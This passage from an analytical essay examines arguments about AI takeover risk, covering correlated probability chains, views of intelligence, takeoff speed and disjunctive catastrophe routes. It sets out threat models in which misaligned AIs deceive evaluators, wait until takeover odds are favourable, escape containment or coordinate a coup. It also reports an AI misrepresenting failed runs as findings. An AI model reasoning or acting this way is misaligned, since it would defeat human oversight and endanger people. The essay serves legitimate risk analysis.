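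Another problem with the random mixing is that it treats the answers to the six questions as unrelated. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In Bates's example, if the first powerful AIs are copies of human brains, that may also make alignment easy, so the answers to those two questions should be correlated.

The two kinds of world above show how much dependence between the links can matter. If each of the five links has a probability of 80% or 20% at random, independently of the others, 81% of the products fall below 3%, and their average is 3%. If the links are instead all at 80% or all at 20%, with equal chance, only half of the products fall below 3%, and the average rises to 16%. Bates's finding that most worlds are low-risk is therefore less secure than it looks, and this problem is separate from the choice of average. The finding was also weaker among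 the self-described experts, whose answers put only about 35–40% of the results below 3%.

Critics also objected that Bates varied the numbers but kept Carlsmith's chain of steps fixed. Bates admitted that this chain effectively assumes only one dangerous AI. If containing the first doesn't help contain the next, the risk is higher. In the discussion, Bates agreed that the chance of AI causing something bad was well above 1.6%, but wasn't sure that a better structure would raise the estimate for this kind of catastrophe. A follow-up essay allowed either alignment or catastrophe to come first, and the estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell by about a third.

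## Does one view of intelligence lie behind belief in every link?

A person's view of intelligence is one thing that could make their answers about all five links rise or fall together. They have a reason to accept each link if they see intelligence as a single general power that changes everything once it passes a threshold, and a reason to doubt each link if they see it as many separate skills plus a large stock of knowledge. If this hypothesis is right, much of the dispute over the five links is a single disagreement about what intelligence is.

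### Two views of intelligence

Yudkowsky thinks of intelligence as "optimisation power", the ability to steer the world towards outcomes that would almost never happen by chance. On this account, planning a war and designing a rocket draw on the same ability. His best-known evidence is the gap between chimpanzees and humans. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, describes how he used it against the AI researcher François Chollet, arguing that humans are a bit like chimps but cleverer, and that humans control the future of both species.

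MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* adds an argument from science. Human brains can do astrophysics and abstract mathematics, even though evolution never selected for skill at either. The abilities it did select for must therefore have been general enough to cover both.

One objection is that the threshold exists but there isn't another one above us. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) quotes the argument that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they can't think abstractly at all. On this argument, a mind that can think abstractly and knows a lot about minds could understand much about others more capable than itself. If so, a superhuman AI might be far ahead of us without leaving us as helpless as chimps.

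Hanson puts much more weight on accumulated content. His example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team had working hypertext, video conferencing and the first computer mouse shown to the public. Despite this head start in computing, the team never became radically more productive, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

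The engineer Eric Drexler pictures advanced AI as a growing set of services, each doing a bounded task, with no need for a single agent behind them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) raises a philosophical version of the same doubt. It argues that general intelligence is "not a unified capacity" and that AI will probably be superhuman in some fields and worse than people in others.

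### From one power to five links

*Sudden jump.* If intelligence is one power, a system that reaches human level in science has reached it nearly everywhere, and MIRI sees no reason for it to stop there. People have tiny working memories and many biases, while software improves with more computing power. Any one of several advantages could take AI past us, and it would stay at human level for long only if its progress happened to stall within a narrow range. If intelligence is many skills, AI passes us in each at a different time, perhaps years apart. But a software intelligence explosion needs only the skills used in AI research, and AIs that had those could do the separate work each remaining skill requires. On this second view, a jump would be slower and less even, but still possible.

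*Single leading system.* Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, agreed that how far the best competitor pulls ahead depends partly on whether quality comes from a few crucial choices or many small ones, and on how easily information leaks. If general intelligence rests on a few deep insights, whoever finds them first could leave everyone else behind, but if it rests on thousands of small ones, rivals can copy, buy or rediscover most of them. Yudkowsky also stressed how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement, which he thought explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Hanson observed that farming and industry produced much less lopsided winners than the first forms of life did, and attributed this mainly to leakier information.

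A person can hold the first view and still reject this link. Bensinger expects powerful general AI but also expects it to spread to many developers.

*Misaligned goals.* MIRI imagines choosing at random from all the plans that would succeed at a very hard project, such as running a copy of a human brain at high speed. Most of these plans would involve gathering resources and removing threats, because these help with almost any aim. The danger would therefore come with the ability to do very hard things. If skills are separate, though, a system could be excellent at designing proteins without planning anything about the wider world.

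This derivation needs the extra assumption that training produces plans more like random ones than like a decent person's, which doesn't follow from general intelligence. If abilities carry over easily between tasks, good behaviour might too. Wallace suspected that people may need to understand an AI's goals to build such a capable system at all.

*Failed response.* If intelligence is one general ability, a system could understand its overseers as well as it understands physics, and it would become able to deceive them as its other abilities improved. A system with separate skills might be very good at physics but bad at deception, which would give people more warning. But uneven ability could also make the response worse, because good results on one kind of safety test would be little evidence of how the system would do on other kinds. MIRI is also pessimistic for a reason that doesn't follow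 from any theory of intelligence, which is that neither AI researchers nor the wider world was taking the problem seriously in April 2023.

*Decisive move.* MIRI argues that having ability in all the sciences at once is worth more than having each ability separately, because each discovery leads to others. A single system with that combined ability might find a weapon or strategy that nobody could counter. Hanson thinks much of the world's power lies in knowledge and equipment spread among millions of people, which a newcomer would have to acquire bit by bit. An AI whose skills were separate could also fail because it lacked one that its plan required. A plan that needed only one exceptional skill, such as designing a virus, would avoid this problem.

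The first view most directly supports the sudden jump and the decisive move. Each of the other three links requires a further premise about rivals, training or institutions. The hypothesis is therefore too strong if it means that one belief is enough to support all five links.

### Do Carlsmith's reviewers fit the pattern?

If a shared view drives people's estimates, those who give one premise a high probability should tend to give the others high probabilities too. In June 2023 a forum writer tested this on the probabilities given by reviewers of Carlsmith's report. After converting them to log-odds, the writer found that most correlations between premises were positive.

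The writer put little trust in the statistics. There were only about a dozen reviewers, and the correlations aren't independent because they all come from the same people. The writer also left out one reviewer and used the same merged figure for several of Soares's stages. A test that treated the correlations as independent gave a significant result, but the writer said it deserved almost no trust.

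Nine reviewers gave a separate number for each of the six premises, so the calculation can be repeated without filling in missing numbers. Of the 15 pairs of premises, 12 are positively correlated. The strongest correlation, 0.91, is between premise 3 (safe systems are much harder to build) and premise 5 (power-seeking AI goes on to disempower humanity). It is still 0.86 without Thorstad, who gave both premises very low probabilities.

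These correlations affect the joint probability. Multiplying each reviewer's six probabilities and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2%. Averaging the nine answers to each premise and then multiplying the six averages gives 5.6%.

A smaller case shows why. Suppose that one reviewer gives two premises 90% each and another gives them 10% each. Their products are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. The average for each premise is 50%, and 50% × 50% is only 25%. In general,

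average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

for two premises, where the covariance is positive if the same people tend to be high on both.

Multiplying can also give 11.2%, using a method that shows what the plain averages leave out. The nine reviewers start with equal weight. Whenever a premise turns out to be true, those who thought it likely get more weight, in proportion to the probability they gave it. The next premise's average then uses the new weights.

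| Premise | Plain average | Average once the earlier premises have held |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 62% | 62% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 67% | 64% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 52% | 62% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 58% | 66% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 53% | 74% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 84% | 94% |
| All six | 5.6% | 11.2% |

By the fifth premise, the two most worried of the nine, Kokotajlo and Lifland, together have 59% of the weight, up from 22% at the start. The forum writer thinks people find this adjustment the hardest to make. If you expected the first four premises to fail and they all held, your reasoning about the fifth probably deserves less trust. It then makes sense to move towards the views of the people who expected them to hold, even if you don't understand how they got it right.

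The 11.2% is the right average if each reviewer's whole set of answers is equally likely to be correct, but Kokotajlo and Lifland contribute 73% of it. Without them, the two methods give 3.9% and 2.8%. The median of the nine products is 3.5%.

General pessimism or reading the same authors would also produce these correlations, so this evidence doesn't show that the reviewers' views of *intelligence* cause them. The forum writer suggests several smaller habits of thought instead. Someone who expects abrupt changes in many fields may rate premises 3 and 5 highly, while someone who thinks incentives are powerful may rate premises 2 and 4 highly. One anonymous reviewer gave 90% for disempowerment but only 10% for the serious failures that would come first, which is hard to explain by a single cause.

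Carlsmith's premises also don't include a sudden jump or a single leading system, so his reviewers' estimates can test only part of the hypothesis. For premises 3 to 5, which bear most directly on takeover, multiplying each reviewer's probabilities and then averaging the results gives 22%, while averaging the probabilities first and then multiplying gives 16%. The difference is noticeable but much smaller than in the invented example where a jump affects every other link.

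### How unified is AI ability?

Evidence about AI itself might show which view is closer to the truth. Researchers usually look for a common factor, a single number per model that accounts for most of the differences in scores across many tests. Psychologists have done the same with people since 1904, and a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in their scores.

For AI models the share is often higher. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model versions with scores on all twelve benchmarks and found that one component accounted for 79% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The kind of test makes little difference. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

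Part of this pattern arises because models improve over time. A model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost everything, so skills will be highly correlated across models released over several years even if they are barely related. When Zhu adjusted for release dates, the main factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation fell from 75% to 60%, though the size of the fall is very uncertain with so few models.

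The factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that its share on four benchmarks peaked at 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It fell to 64% for models released after September 2024, when companies began releasing models specialised in reasoning. This is weak evidence, because the first figure comes from only eight models and the second from four.

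Even a strong factor doesn't show that the models have a single underlying ability. Under a theory dating from 1916, human test scores could all be correlated because each test draws on an overlapping sample of many small abilities. AI models' scores could also rise together because the models learn from much the same internet text and their developers work to improve the same benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all.

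A second, smaller factor in Epoch AI's data slightly favours the contingent world. It separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which matched what Anthropic was known to be working on. A milder split persisted in 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model scored a record 170 points in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

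This distinction affects how likely a sudden jump is. In a deep world, an AI that became far better at research would also become far better at strategy and persuasion, even if nobody trained it for them. In a contingent world, somebody would have to train it for those skills, and people might notice or decide against it. The difference is smaller if the AIs themselves choose what to train.

A common factor also compares models only with one another. One model can beat all the others at every task and still be worse than people at some of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had helped solve long-open mathematical problems before its release and scored 98% on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave the same model tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI, and its work met 65% of the requirements they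 would set for an employee. In one pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test.

The results were similar in the next round, in November, when none of six models met the standard for Epoch AI's staff, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The six included the two models at the top of Epoch AI's benchmark index, so even a leading score doesn't show that a model can do such work to a professional standard. A single index also misses a small part of the differences between models. Zhu found that one index predicted 77% of the variation in held-out benchmarks of professional and agent work, while three factors predicted 81%, though that advantage disappeared with some prediction methods.

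The models did best on clearly defined tasks and worst on those that needed judgement. An AI would need a great deal of judgement to seize power, and it would have no score to practise against and perhaps only one attempt. On this evidence, an AI could be far beyond us in mathematics before it was able to seize power. But such gaps can close. By October, Hong and colleagues had dropped one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the newer model "almost" AGI but says it still falls well behind people in important areas.

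AI ability now looks more unified than a collection of unrelated services would be, but less unified than it would be if intelligence were a single power. The evidence against the extreme versions of both views is stronger than the evidence for any view in between.

### What a common cause does to the joint probability

The previous section's example had two equally likely worlds, one where every link has an 80% chance and one where every link has a 20% chance. We can now read the first as the world where intelligence is one power and the second as the world where it is many skills. The joint probability was about 16%. The five links therefore lower the probability only as much as 2.6 independent links at 50% each would, since 0.5 to the power of 2.6 is about 16%.

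The same dependence makes the estimate fragile. If we learned that intelligence is many skills, the probability of each link would drop to 20% and the joint probability would fall to 0.03%, about one five-hundredth of what it was. Learning that intelligence is one power would only double the joint probability, to 33%. The drop to 0.03% is probably too extreme, because some links have support that doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence. If each link still had a 40% chance when intelligence is many skills, the joint probability would fall to about 1%.

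Sceptics face the same problem in reverse. Someone who is 90% sure of the 20% world should put the joint probability at 3.3%, because the other world contributes almost all the risk. That is about a hundred times the answer they would get by assuming their view is correct.

Yudkowsky disputes how much such doubts should affect people who are confident of disaster. In a conversation that MIRI quotes, Aryeh Englander asked whether he should be less certain, given that most rival ways of thinking about AI imply a lower risk. Yudkowsky answered that being unsure how rockets work doesn't make a rocket more likely to land on target. He added that recruiting more optimists with different theories wouldn't make a badly understood flying machine fly.

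The rocket analogy is a good reply to someone who treats ignorance as a fifty-fifty chance of survival, but Englander was asking whether building AI is like launching a rocket at all. If Yudkowsky's view implied a 95% risk and its rivals 5%, giving the rivals a 30% weight would bring the overall risk down to 68%. To stay near 95%, he has to give them almost no weight. He argues that every hard problem attracts optimists who don't see the difficulty, so their existence is no evidence that the problem is easy. That justifies ignoring the number of optimists, but the weight their views deserve still depends on how good their arguments are.

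## Does the danger depend on a sudden jump?

A fast takeover includes a sudden jump by definition, so ruling out the jump rules out the fast takeover. AI might still take control of the world in some other way. How much of the classic argument holds without a jump depends on which steps need one, a question people only began to work through in detail around 2018.

A sudden jump can also come from continuous growth if it is steep enough. The blog essay *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this growth to Mount Everest, which is steep but has no breaks in its slope. The essay describes a model by Tom Davidson in which progress is gradual and continuous, but AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years and becomes significantly superhuman a year later.

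### The case against a discontinuity

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives the best-known argument for continuous progress. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. That earlier AI would already transform the world, producing economic growth almost as fast and military abilities almost as great as the more powerful AI would. A discontinuity would mean that growth jumped from 3% a year to 3,000% without first passing through 30%.

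The usual counterexample to gradual progress is the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimps for skill at science or technology, so a fairly small change in what it selected for could make a huge difference to those skills. AI developers, by contrast, are always working on useful abilities, so they are less likely to miss such an easy gain.

Christiano wasn't certain of this. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He also didn't conclude that continuous progress would be safe.

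### The critics who noticed the dependence

Ben Garfinkel, later one of Carlsmith's reviewers, examined how well the published arguments held up in his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* He noted that in the standard story a single system leaps past every other AI and every human, and he didn't see why we should expect such a leap. He also warned of "justification drift", in which a community stays just as worried about AI while its reasons change. That can be a sign of motivated reasoning.

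In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, traced how the reasons for concern about AI were changing. He found that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* used the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities to support three claims: that people can't solve alignment by trial and error, that a misaligned AI will behave well until it is strong enough to turn on us (the "treacherous turn"), and that one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Newer arguments did not assume a jump, but their proponents had generally worked them out in less detail.

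The charge of drift is partly fair. But Yudkowsky said in 2008 that his argument would still hold if the explosive phase lasted two years, so this part of the defence predates the criticism. Changing the reasons for a view also doesn't make it weaker if the new reasons are better, as they can be.

Garfinkel developed his criticism in an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He separated two jumps that the classic story combines. In the first, which he called the "brain in a box" scenario, a world with only narrow and fairly unimportant AI suddenly gains one system about as capable as a person. In the second, that system becomes superintelligent. Bostrom and others had discussed the second jump at length, but Garfinkel found very little written in defence of the first.

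If AI instead learns to do people's tasks a few at a time, the first system that can do all of them will already be far better than people at most of them. Many other very capable systems will also exist by then.

### No chance to correct errors

After a sudden jump, developers would face a system very different from anything they had tested, and they might not be able to recover from their first serious mistake. Garfinkel expects mistakes to be much easier to recover from if progress is gradual. Developers would see small failures in weak systems before large ones in strong systems, could adapt their safety methods as they went, and would have AI tools to help them examine other AIs. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* similarly says that making each generation of AI safe will probably depend on help from the previous one.

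*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* points out that many small steps can add up to as much danger as one leap. Suppose a single leap carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If developers cover the same distance in ten steps with a 2% risk each, the total risk is still 18%. To cut the total to 5%, they would have to reduce each step's risk to about 0.5%. Going gradually helps only if people learn enough from each system to make the next one safer.

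Even if AI improves gradually, people may not fix misalignment in time. One reader of Adamczewski's summary thought that an early system's misalignment might be obvious but hard to fix, and that people would keep using the system because it was "aligned enough" at its current level of ability. Another reader imagined decades of worsening accidents, with some countries banning the research and others speeding it up in the hope that smarter systems would help with alignment. That reader was confident that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough, but less confident about faster ones.

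Attempts to correct an AI can also hide the problem. Bensinger and colleagues warn that developers who reject AIs with visibly dangerous thoughts during training may end up with AIs whose dangerous thoughts are harder to see.

So continuous progress weakens this step much less if it takes months than if it takes years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* doesn't assume a discontinuity, but it still predicts that people will have no time for "slow trial and error" on many of the problems that very fast progress would bring.

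### Good behaviour until resistance is hopeless

Garfinkel has a similar objection to the treacherous turn. If training tends to produce deceptive systems, and millions of AI systems are in use, people should notice clumsy deception long before any system deceives well enough to be dangerous. He gives the example of a simulated robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it appeared to be holding the object. He adds that children lie a lot even though adults often catch them. Even if each lie has a 90% chance of going unnoticed, the chance that 20 independent lies all go unnoticed is 12%.

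Bensinger and colleagues largely accept that clumsy deception will come first. They point to tests from 2024 in which models reasoned incompetently about when to lie to their evaluators. They complain that people see how bad the early attempts are and conclude too soon that the behaviour is harmless.

They also have a stronger reply, which doesn't depend on speed. An AI with no real chance of taking over is in a different situation from one with a real chance, however gradually its abilities grew. They compare testing the first kind of AI to testing a candidate for high office by giving the candidate power in a board game, knowing they are being watched. The candidate will behave well, and you will learn nothing about what they would do in office.

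In a simple model, a misaligned AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and carrying on as it is at some value v in between. It will try to take over once its chance of success exceeds v. If that chance jumps from almost nothing to 95%, the first attempt will probably succeed whatever v is.

With continuous progress, an AI's chance of winning rises through every value. An AI with a v of 0.9 would still wait until it was likely to win. But one with a v of 0.1, perhaps because it expects its developer to retrain or replace it soon, would try as soon as its chance passed 10%, and would probably fail. An AI that overestimated its chances would also try too early and probably fail. Under continuous progress, then, the treacherous turn works only if nearly every misaligned system is patient and judges its own strength well, or if people ignore the failures of those that don't.

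### One system against the world

The idea that one system could defeat everyone else depends most heavily on a sudden jump. If progress were gradual, the leading system's rivals would be only slightly weaker and could unite against it. Garfinkel notes that if a single AI contributes more to AI research than all others combined, some kind of jump must already have happened.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a leader could gain such an advantage without a sudden jump. He started from Christiano's remark that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In his view, a great power with a 30-year technological lead could have conquered the world at several points in the past 300 years. In naval warfare, for example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress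 is 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it is 100 times faster, about four months should be.

Such leads are fairly common in technology. The leader wouldn't need to produce more ideas than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everyone else's public ideas as well as its own secret ones. Spies might not shorten the lead much. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a takeoff at 30% or more.

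He later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The mistake was to treat a lead measured in ideas as if it were a lead measured in time. Some invented numbers show why this matters:

| | Before the speed-up | After a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| New ideas that rivals find each year | 10 | 100 |
| Lead needed to conquer the world | 30 years (300 ideas) | 3 years (300 ideas) |
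| What 30 secret ideas are worth | 3 years | 0.3 years |

A project that starts three years ahead has 30 secret ideas. Once everyone speeds up, those ideas give it a lead of less than four months, and it needs ten times as many to win. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

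How hard it is depends on where the leader's ideas come from. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the projects are like identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. In the table, a three-year lead would then grow from 30 ideas to 300, which is just enough. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, the other projects can use them too, and the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

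The correction therefore most weakens the scenario that Kokotajlo started with, in which progress is spread across the whole economy. It does less to weaken the case for a software intelligence explosion, where a company's own AIs do most of the research and the company can keep the results in-house. Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. He pictured AIs that had taken over the company using it to gain control of the government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some underhand methods, rather than by going to war with the United States. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could.

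### The argument without a jump

A single system would have to be well ahead of the next-best AI to defeat all the others, but even without a sudden jump, humans may lose control if AIs in general are well ahead of them. As Adamczewski describes it, Christiano and Katja Grace argue that if misaligned AIs spread through the economy before anyone solves alignment, human values will gradually lose their influence over the future.

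The AI researcher Richard Ngo restated the case along these lines in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). In his version, people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these AIs will pursue large-scale goals of their own, the goals will conflict with ours, and the AIs will end up in control of humanity's future. None of these claims requires a sudden jump or a single leader. Ngo treats the speed of development as one of several things that affect whether people can keep control, along with how well they understand the AIs, how tightly they restrict the AIs' use and how well they coordinate.

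A takeover without a jump might still be abrupt. By the time Kokotajlo withdrew his earlier argument, he thought the most likely disaster was one in which many powerful AIs, already at work throughout society, decided together that it was time to launch something like a coup. The seizure might take days, but it would follow years of growth and involve many systems, so it would lack the first two of the five links.

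### Does the 2025 book need a jump?

Harms writes that questions of takeoff speed are "not load-bearing" for the main argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and credits Bentham's Bulldog with seeing this. But Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that it still relies on a rapid takeoff for its claim that humanity gets only one chance at alignment.

MIRI's essay "The Problem", which Bensinger and colleagues wrote separately from the book, is a good place to check. Its main claims are that AI won't stop at human level, that superintelligence will pursue goals, that these will be the wrong goals, and that this would be lethal. None of them mentions a jump. Speed comes up repeatedly in the supporting arguments, though:

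- Human-level AI is likely to lead "quickly" to superintelligence, as the rapid progress in Go is meant to show.
- Developers will have to solve many alignment problems on the "first critical try", with little time to practise.
- Superintelligence will "very quickly" gain a decisive strategic advantage over humans. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person would do about 200 years' worth of thinking every week, although experiments would hold it back.

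The conclusion doesn't depend on the first of these, which is a forecast, because a superintelligence that arrived slowly would still be a superintelligence. The forecast is also the weakest of them as a general rule. A reader of the essay objected that Bensinger and colleagues exaggerate when they write that AI far outperforms people at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all. Go fits that pattern, but radiologists still work alongside AI in breast screening.

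Unlike Bostrom's version, the third claim doesn't require one AI to be ahead of the others, because it is about an advantage over *humans*.

The second is harder to separate from speed. Bensinger and colleagues argue that some problems won't appear until an AI is strong enough to take over, which would apply at any pace. But they also rely on time being short, and much of the case for slower progress is that people could use the extra time to find these problems in milder forms.

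Speed matters even more to the argument on the other side. Bentham's Bulldog expects near misses that lead to a ban, and years in which AI can help with alignment research. Both take time. If a jump left no time for either, and his other figures stayed the same, his estimate would rise from 2.6% to

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 22%

Harms doubts that the extra years would help as much as the blogger thinks. An AI good enough to do alignment research may be misaligned, so people would have to check its work. Checking most of it isn't enough if one hidden flaw can ruin the plan.

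Harms is therefore right that the book's thesis can stand without a fast takeoff, but MIRI's confidence is harder to justify without one. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. An estimate that high allows only a small chance that people would learn enough from a slow takeoff to prevent extinction. The leaders' argument against waiting to see what happens also depends explicitly on how fast AI is advancing.

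### Which claims survive

The table compares a discontinuity, continuous growth over months, and continuous growth over years. Only the first two can count as a sudden jump.

| Claim | Discontinuity | Continuous, over months | Continuous, over years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can't correct their errors in time | Stands | Mostly stands | Weakens |
| Misaligned AI behaves well until it can win | Stands | Weakens | Weakens further, as more systems have a chance to slip up |
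| One system can defeat everyone else | Stands, if it keeps its lead | Possible if most progress is secret | Fails, unless one project does a large share of the research |
| Misaligned AIs together could overpower humanity | Stands | Stands | Stands, if people fail to use the extra time |

A fast takeover by one system is thus possible without a discontinuity, but it still requires some form of sudden jump. Misaligned takeover in general doesn't require the first link, and evidence against a jump makes it less likely only because people would have more time.

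Without a jump, the argument depends more on misaligned goals, because the goals have to stay wrong through years of testing and repair. Garfinkel has doubts about this step too. He told Lempel and colleagues that most possible ways to build an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but nobody expects airliners to fly with open windows, because engineers don't choose designs at random. By 2020 he thought an existential AI accident was roughly one-tenth as likely as he had when he first read *Superintelligence*. He compared the book's argument to a mathematical proof that has a doubtful assumption and some missing steps, but whose theorem may still be true.

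## Is takeover one narrow path or many?

An argument with a doubtful step can still have a true conclusion, because the same conclusion may follow in other ways. Many of the people most worried about AI think that many routes lead to disaster and very few lead to safety. Some of their arguments show that one of the five links could hold for any of several reasons, which makes a fast takeover more likely. Others describe catastrophes that don't depend on the five links, which raise the total risk from AI but not the probability of a fast takeover.

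### Several reasons for one link

Yudkowsky's blog post of December 2008, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, gives three arguments for a sudden jump, each short enough to fit on a T-shirt:

- Computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months while people do the research, so what happens when computers do it?
- Human brains have nearly the same design as chimpanzee brains but are far more powerful, so small improvements must go a long way.
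- Human brains have only four times the volume of chimp brains, and an AI might suddenly gain a thousand times as much hardware.

Any one of these could be enough. Yudkowsky quoted the observation that lawyers avoid arguing from a list of alternatives. A prosecutor who says the accused killed for money, out of jealousy, or for revenge sounds unsure, even though the accused is more likely to have had at least one of these motives than any particular one.

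If n independent routes each have probability q, then

P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If there are three independent routes to a jump, each with a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49%. In the invented example used earlier, a jump had a 20% chance and a fast takeover had a 4.7% chance. Raising the chance of a jump to 49% would raise the chance of a fast takeover to 11.5%.

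The formula overstates the chance that at least one route holds if the routes depend on the same assumption, as the chimp and hardware arguments seem to. Suppose there is a 25% chance that extra intelligence is as powerful as the chimp comparison suggests, and that each argument has an 80% chance of holding if it is and no chance if it isn't. Each argument still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one holds is just under 25% instead of 49%.

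A commenter complained that Yudkowsky kept showing that an intelligence explosion was possible and implying that it was inevitable. Another commenter, apparently Hanson, put the chance that a single AI would suddenly take over the world and kill or enslave everyone below 1%, but said that even 1% was serious. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky accepted $10 and agreed to pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody built a superintelligence with no attention to safety and the world survived. That bet makes sense only if he thought such an outcome very unlikely.

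The post also makes what Yudkowsky called an "antiprediction", a claim that sounds bold but only avoids singling out a small range of possibilities. He reasoned that an AI that improves itself explosively will probably need either fewer than 10^15 sequential computing steps or more than 10^19, because the range between them is narrow. At two billion steps a second, these limits are about six days and 160 years, so takeoff would last less than a week or more than a century, and faster AIs would overtake the slow ones.

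Yudkowsky admitted that this version of the argument was naive. It works only if the plausible range is enormous. If the range ran from 10^13 to 10^21 steps, or from about an hour and a half to 16,000 years, the "narrow" middle would cover half the powers of ten in it. AI research also depends on experiments and chip deliveries, which take days to years, and this is a reason to expect a time in the middle.

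### Alternatives at every step

Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) extends this approach from the jump to the whole takeover scenario. Sotala thought that the standard account, in which one AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over, made people overlook other scenarios and invited the fair criticism that it had too many "burdensome details". He listed alternatives at each step, and the table sorts them by whether they fit a fast takeover.

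| Question | Options that fit | Options that don't |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the AI's advantage? | Decisive | "Major": enough to kill ten million people or more, but not to dominate the world |
| Where does its ability come from? | Spare hardware, faster thinking or self-improvement, if the rise is sudden | A gradual shift of power to AI |
| How does it become free to act? | It escapes, people release it, or it stays confined but people follow all its advice | None |
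| How many AIs are involved? | One | Several |

The possibility in the third row makes the failed response more likely. Discussions of containment usually assume that the developers want to keep the AI under control. Sotala gives reasons they might release it: profit or competition, crime, ethical conviction, desperation, or confidence that it is safe. Stronger containment would reduce the chance that the AI escapes, but not the chance that someone lets it out. If those chances are 10% and 30%, and independent, the AI has a 37% chance of getting free.

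Sotala also argues that an AI may need only a few "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people, and could be mediocre at everything else. This makes the decisive move possible for a wider range of systems, including ones that nobody would call superintelligent. How skilled the AI has to be depends on the defences it faces. If defences against engineered viruses are weak, for example, a less skilled AI could be dangerous.

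Two of Sotala's four example scenarios involve a decisive advantage, and only one of them is a fast takeover. In the other, a single strategy AI gains control in small steps. Google follows its advice, grows too powerful for society to stop, and unknowingly helps the AI sabotage its rivals. A takeover that starts slowly can still end suddenly. Sotala's earlier paper, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), notes that such routes can combine, since an AI that has gained power gradually could later find a way to become far more capable.

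### Catastrophe without the chain

Sotala's remaining two scenarios have neither a single leading system nor a decisive advantage. In one, companies and governments hand over more and more functions until AIs make all the decisions. In the other, many weak, misaligned AIs attack despite poor odds because each expects a stronger AI to arrive soon and make its odds even worse. They do enormous damage before people contain them.

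*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the familiar "decisive" hypothesis of an open takeover with an "accumulative" one, in which AI gradually weakens economic and political structures until some triggering event causes a collapse from which society can't recover. The accumulative catastrophe doesn't require an AI to seek power.

Adding such routes can lower the probability of a fast takeover. Suppose a fast takeover has a 5% chance if nothing else happens first, and there is a 10% chance that society collapses before any AI is capable of one. The chance of a fast takeover is then 4.5%, while the total risk of either outcome is 14.5%. People who argue that doom is disjunctive usually mean the total risk.

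### Survival as the narrow target

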